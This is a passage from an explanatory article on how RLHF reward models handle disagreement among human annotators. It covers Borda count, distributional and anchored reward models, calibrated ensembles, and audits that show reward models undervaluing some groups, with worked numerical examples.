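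Some people may have no preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' answers range from stable preferences to responses that reflect no preference at all, and that researchers should find out which kind they have before deciding how to combine them. In Wu's experiment, people defended choices they had never made, which suggests that this is a real problem.

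Training can also turn a small gap into a large difference in behaviour. In the ideal case, it multiplies the chatbot's original odds of writing A instead of B by e^(β × gap), where β sets how strongly training favours high scores. The table shows the result for a gap of 0.41 and a chatbot that was equally likely to write either response before training.

| β | How often the chatbot writes A instead of B |
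|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 98% |

At the highest setting, the chatbot almost never gives the response that 40 per cent of people prefer. Many developers also train the reward model on majority labels, which raises the gap well above 0.41.

### Ranking by Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies the effects of hidden context, which is anything that influences people's choices but isn't part of the reward model's input. The annotator's identity is one example, since developers usually pool everyone's choices anonymously.

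They proved that Bradley–Terry training then ranks responses by a voting rule called Borda count. A response's Borda count is the average probability that a person prefers it to another response in the set.

Suppose a user shows a chatbot the festival comment and asks whether it is hateful. The chatbot could say that the comment is hateful, that people disagree about it, or that it is harmless. Six of ten annotators rank "hateful" first, then "disputed", then "harmless". The other four think the comment is merely rude, and rank "disputed" first, then "harmless", then "hateful".

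| Reply | Preferred to "hateful" | Preferred to "disputed" | Preferred to "harmless" | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hateful" | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| "Disputed" | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| "Harmless" | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers "hateful" to each of the other replies, but "disputed" has the highest Borda count. The Bradley–Terry scores that best fit these votes are 0.31 for "disputed", 0 for "hateful" and −1.24 for "harmless". With these scores, the reward model predicts that 58 per cent of people prefer "disputed" to "hateful", when only 40 per cent do. Its predictions for the other two pairs are also off by 18 points. More data wouldn't correct these errors, because no three scores on a single scale can match all three vote shares.

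Training the reward model on majority labels would reverse the result and rank "hateful" first, because a majority prefers it in both of its comparisons. The developers would have decided what the chatbot says about a contested comment by choosing how to prepare the data.

The Borda result may be the better one here. Halpern and colleagues explain in their survey that the rule favours responses acceptable to most people over those that divide them, although critics complain that this rewards blandness. But the winner also depends on which other replies the annotators saw. Without "harmless", "hateful" would beat "disputed" by 60 to 40. With three paraphrases of "harmless" in the set, the Borda count for "disputed" would rise to 85 per cent, even though nobody's opinion had changed.

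Annotators can also gain by lying. If the six who favour "hateful" claimed to prefer "harmless" to "disputed", the Borda count for "disputed" would fall to 40 per cent and "hateful" would win.

Borda count also doesn't account for how much each choice matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Suppose 80 per cent of the students are wealthy and lose 1 point when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20 per cent gain 20 points. Mentioning it would raise the average benefit by 3.2 points, but students would prefer the response without it in four out of five comparisons.

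The researchers prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the average benefit. They don't recommend simply giving more weight to strong preferences, because the people with the most extreme preferences could then dominate.

The Borda theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every response. Real reward models must score new responses too, so their scores depend on one another. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this dependence can make some simple reward models rank response A below response B even when every annotator prefers A.

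### Giving each response a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to have the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each response. In one version, every response has a mean, μ, and a spread, σ, and

probability that a person prefers A = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A second version divides the range into evenly spaced scores and assigns each a probability. The spread is meant to capture hidden context such as disagreement between people, and not the reward model's own lack of knowledge.

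They tested both versions on a dataset from Anthropic in which annotators had judged half of the comparisons by which response was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. The reward model didn't know which instruction applied. To measure the effect of hidden context, the researchers calculated

r² = variation between responses' means / (that variation + average squared spread)

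which is lower when hidden context has more influence. In the mean-and-spread version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The second version showed the same pattern (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41).

The researchers then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1 per cent of the prompts. The two new models did so for 30.5 and 32.1 per cent when the researchers compared average scores. Those rates fell to 20.3 and 13.4 per cent when the researchers scored each response by the first percentile of its distribution, so that a response had to look acceptable even by an unfavourable standard. The new models judged helpfulness with about 66 per cent accuracy, compared with 68.2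 per cent for the ordinary model.

The hidden context in this experiment was a difference between two sets of instructions, so the results don't show that the method can detect disagreement between people who follow the same instructions. Scoring replies by a low percentile also gives more weight to people who object to them. A reply with a mean of 1 and a spread of 1 has a first percentile of −1.33, while a duller reply with a mean of 0 and a spread of 0.2 has a first percentile of −0.47. The duller reply scores higher because fewer people strongly object to it. Combining the safety rules of different groups, as Oesterling and colleagues suggested, has a similar effect.

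### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined real disagreements in two preference datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, and four annotators compared each pair. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. The researchers called a pair divisive if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This definition covered 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2.

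They read samples of the divisive pairs and identified ten causes. A pair could have several.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt allows different interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, as in poems and stories | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
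| What the chatbot is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Few of these causes concern values. Length is the most common, and over 75 per cent of the disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. None of the disagreements sampled from HelpSteer2 was about safety. Safety and refusals matter more in MultiPref, which includes prompts from a dataset about harmful requests. Annotators disagreed on one of its pairs over whether a chatbot should describe acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet.

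Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotator mistakes. That is plausible for disagreements about length, but it rests on the researchers' own reading of the pairs. Unlike in VariErr, nobody asked the annotators to review their choices, so some of the apparent preferences could be careless clicks.

The researchers then tested whether reward models score pairs of responses differently when annotators disagree about them. On HelpSteer2, a model trained to predict combined scores on the five-point scale scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on which was better, and 1.22 points apart when they were divided. The gap was 1.34 points when annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. A chatbot trained with such a model would learn to favour one of two disputed responses almost as strongly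 as it learns to favour a response that annotators agree is better.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models could at least identify the divisive pairs. They measured how often a model would rank a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random agreed one. This measure, called AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. When they treated a small gap between a pair's scores as a sign of disagreement, the AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing.

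Their own models predicted distributions of scores and learned from every annotator's answer. The version that predicted a mean and spread reached 0.615 on MultiPref, and the version that predicted the share of annotators giving each score reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. Both scored about 0.16 higher than an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Accuracy at predicting which response people preferred hardly changed.

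Even at the better figure, a model would rank the two pairs wrongly about a third of the time. Since so many disagreements are about length and format, the models may also have learned mainly which differences in style divide people. A developer who wants to find disagreements about harm would need to test the models separately on pairs where people disagree about harm.

Language models that judge responses show the same problem. On MultiPref, one such judge picked a winner in 73.8 per cent of the pairs that annotators disagreed on and 73.1 per cent of those they agreed on. When annotators were divided between a response that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose the one that complied 68 per cent of the time and the refusal 18 per cent. A model would therefore score poorly for following a developer's policy of refusing any request that anyone considers harmful.

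### Why comparisons can't fix the spread

A reward model that gives each response a mean and a spread has a further weakness, because different means and spreads can produce the same predictions. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) sets this out formally. Suppose response A has a mean of 1, response B has a mean of 0, and both have a spread of 1. The model predicts that Φ(1/√2), or 76 per cent of people, will prefer A. If we double all the means and spreads, the prediction is Φ(2/√8), which is still 76 per cent. Adding the same number to every mean doesn't change any prediction either.

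So we can't tell from comparisons whether a spread of 2 indicates a lot of disagreement or only a different unit. Zhang and colleagues' mean-and-spread model partly avoids this problem because it also learns from the strength of people's preferences. It treats a difference of less than 0.5 between two scores as a tie. If the difference has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, the model predicts 38 per cent ties. Doubling the spread reduces this to 20 per cent, so the annotators' actual rate of ties helps to determine the unit.

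Fang and colleagues fix both the unit and the zero point with two anchors. They ask whether each response passes a low bar, τ₁, and a higher one, τ₂. If the shares that pass are q₁ and q₂, and z₁ and z₂ are the points on a standard bell curve with those shares below them, then

spread = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

mean = τ₁ + spread × z₁

Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1. If 84 per cent of judgments put a response above the low bar and 16 per cent put it above the high one, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −1, so the spread is 2/2 = 1 and the mean is −1 + 1 × 1 = 0. If the pass rates for a second response are 69 and 31 per cent, z₁ is 0.5 and z₂ is −0.5, so the spread is 2 and the mean is still 0. The two responses are equally good on average, but judgments of the second vary twice as much.

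In the experiments, those judgments came from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek models acting as judges. These models scored each response, and the researchers set the two bars at fixed points in the range of scores. Each response either passed or failed each bar, so the new reward model could learn a pass rate of 84 per cent only by pooling similar responses. If people had made the judgments, the spread would measure human disagreement. A large spread might still mean that people disagree, since the training also used human votes on pairs, but it might only mean that the other model's scores are hard to predict.

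The anchors improved the reward models. With human votes from MultiPref, they raised the mean-and-spread model's score on RewardBench, a standard test, from 73.2 per cent to between 78.4 and 82.1 per cent. Part of this gain may come from copying the judgment of a stronger model. On a second benchmark, one anchored model scored 58.2 per cent, below the 59.3 per cent of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, though anchors helped there with some other training data.

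Human anchors would need many judges. If eight of ten judges put a response above the low bar and two put it above the high bar, the estimated spread is 1.2. If one judge changes their mind at each bar, making the counts seven and three, the estimate rises to 1.9.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked twenty Malaysians whether individual chatbot responses to prompts on locally sensitive subjects were acceptable, a simpler judgment that comparisons between responses miss. Three people judged the same three responses to each of 107 prompts. For 79 per cent of the prompts, a majority accepted more than one response. A reward model trained only on which response won would have no sign that any others were acceptable.

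The researchers suggest that people accepted several responses because different cultural and historical perspectives can be valid. For example, someone asked when Malaysia became independent might answer 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. But the 79 per cent figure is weak evidence for this explanation. Participants accepted 65 per cent of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, a majority would still have accepted more than one response for about 80 per cent of prompts.

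### Showing separate camps

Even a correctly scaled mean and spread can't show whether people form two camps. If half of people score a response 1 and the other half score it 5, the mean is 3 and the spread is 2. A response whose scores form a single broad hump around 3 can have the same mean and spread.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, use a more flexible method for such cases. Their reward model starts from a random number and gradually adjusts it into a plausible score for the response. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of scores that can have any number of peaks. They compared these distributions with repeated human ratings and report that the distributions tended to have more distinct peaks when people disagreed more.

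Two peaks aren't always evidence that people disagree, though. When the training data contain only comparisons, the researchers give every winning response the same target score and every losing response a target one point lower. A model that can't predict whether a response would win could therefore produce a peak at each target, even if everyone would agree about the response.

Another approach is to train several reward models and give each a weighted vote. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) call a group of reward models pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of models that score one response higher equals the share of people who prefer it. Two models would be enough for the replies about the festival comment. One, with a weight of 0.6, would rank them as the six annotators do, and the other,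 with a weight of 0.4, would rank them as the four do. Together they would reproduce all three vote shares exactly, which no single set of scores can do.

In theory, the number of reward models needed depends on how much error developers will accept, not on the number of annotators. Finding a perfectly calibrated group can take an impractical amount of computation, so Halpern and colleagues add models one at a time. They train the first on the vote shares, train the next on the errors that remain, and adjust each model's weight in the group after each addition.

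They tested this on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Groups of only two to four models matched the vote shares on unseen pairs better than any single model that always picks one winner. The gains levelled off at about six models.

This comparison uses a weak baseline, because it treats a single model's preference as all or nothing. When 60 per cent of people prefer A, such a model can only predict 0 or 100 per cent, so its squared error is at least 0.16. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict 60 per cent and have no error on that pair. For the three replies about the festival comment, the average squared error is 0.11 for the best all-or-nothing model, 0.03 for a single Bradley–Terry model and 0 for the calibrated pair. The results would be more informative if they also showed how well a single model's probabilities matched the votes.

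A calibrated group doesn't necessarily correspond to real groups of people either. Suppose annotators split evenly on every pair of replies. Half might rank the replies "hateful", "disputed", "harmless" from best to worst, and the other half in reverse, so "disputed" would be nobody's first choice. But the votes would be the same if half ranked them "disputed", "hateful", "harmless" and the other half in reverse, which would make "disputed" the first choice of half the annotators. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons without annotators' identities can't show which rankings people hold. They suggest asking people to rank more than two replies at a time.

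They also found that the reward models within each group ranked new responses differently, which they interpret as a sign that the models capture distinct preferences. But models can also differ because they make different mistakes. A better test would check whether each model predicts the choices of particular annotators unusually well, which would require datasets that record who made each choice.

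A developer could use such a group to show users several answers, let them choose a perspective, or sample answers in proportion to the votes. Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested or sensitive issues, so they don't recommend matching the votes in every case. That exception would cover many questions about hate and harm.

### Auditing the scores

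Researchers can also examine a finished reward model directly. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven of them on opinion survey questions and on data from PRISM. Each reward model scored every possible answer to a question, and a formula converted the scores into percentages:

share for an answer = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all the answers

Elle compared these percentages with the answers of people from different demographic groups, scoring each match from 0 to 1. The closest reward model scored 0.930 against PRISM's participants as a whole, and the furthest scored 0.732. Scores varied much more between reward models than between demographic groups, but the models tended to rank the groups in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67 on the survey questions. They best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

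The absolute figures depend partly on the scale of the scores. If people split 60–40 on a question with two answers, a reward model matches them perfectly when its scores differ by 0.41. Multiplying those scores by ten would not change how the model ranks the answers, but it would change the implied split to 98–2. A reward model whose scores barely differ would look close to any evenly divided group, whichever answers it ranked higher. This could also explain some of the agreement about which groups the models match best.

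In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every word and word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer, at least 128,000 per model. Two models from the same developer gave noticeably different results, with words such as "love" and "wonder" scoring highest in one and "freedom" in the other. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, including "homosexuals" in one.

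The researchers also compared the reward models with people, using a website where 12,515 visitors had made about 1.8 million choices between things, people and ideas from Wikipedia. The models scored the same items, about 7,500 of them. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, the models agreed with the human ranking at between 0.22 and 0.39, with an average of 0.29. At that average, a model and the visitors would put two random items in the same order about 65 per cent of the time. Two reward models agreed with each other at 0.55 on average, which means they would order two random items the same way about 78 per cent of the time.

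One of the largest differences was for "Black people", which the visitors ranked about 203rd and the models ranked 6,591st on average. Christian and colleagues suspect that training against harmful content caused this, because the names of minority groups often appear in responses that annotators reject. If so, the reward models made the same kind of error as Perspective API did with "I am a gay man".

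The overall gap from the human ranking is harder to interpret. The website's visitors were volunteers who probably don't represent the general population. They could also see pictures and were asked which of two items they ranked higher, while the models had to name the greatest thing of all. So a reward model could differ from the visitors and still match the people who trained it. The researchers had no data on individual visitors, so they couldn't estimate the noise ceiling.

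Some differences between reward models come from the language models they are built on rather than from the people who labelled the data. A reward model usually starts as a language model already trained on large amounts of text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports consistent differences in values between reward models built on Llama and those built on Gemma. The researchers found the same differences in the original language models. The differences persisted when they trained their own reward models from different language models while controlling for the preference data.

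An auditor who finds that a reward model undervalues a group therefore shouldn't assume that the annotators did too. To test whether the votes or the base model caused it, the auditor could train reward models on the same votes with different base models, then keep the base model fixed and change the votes.
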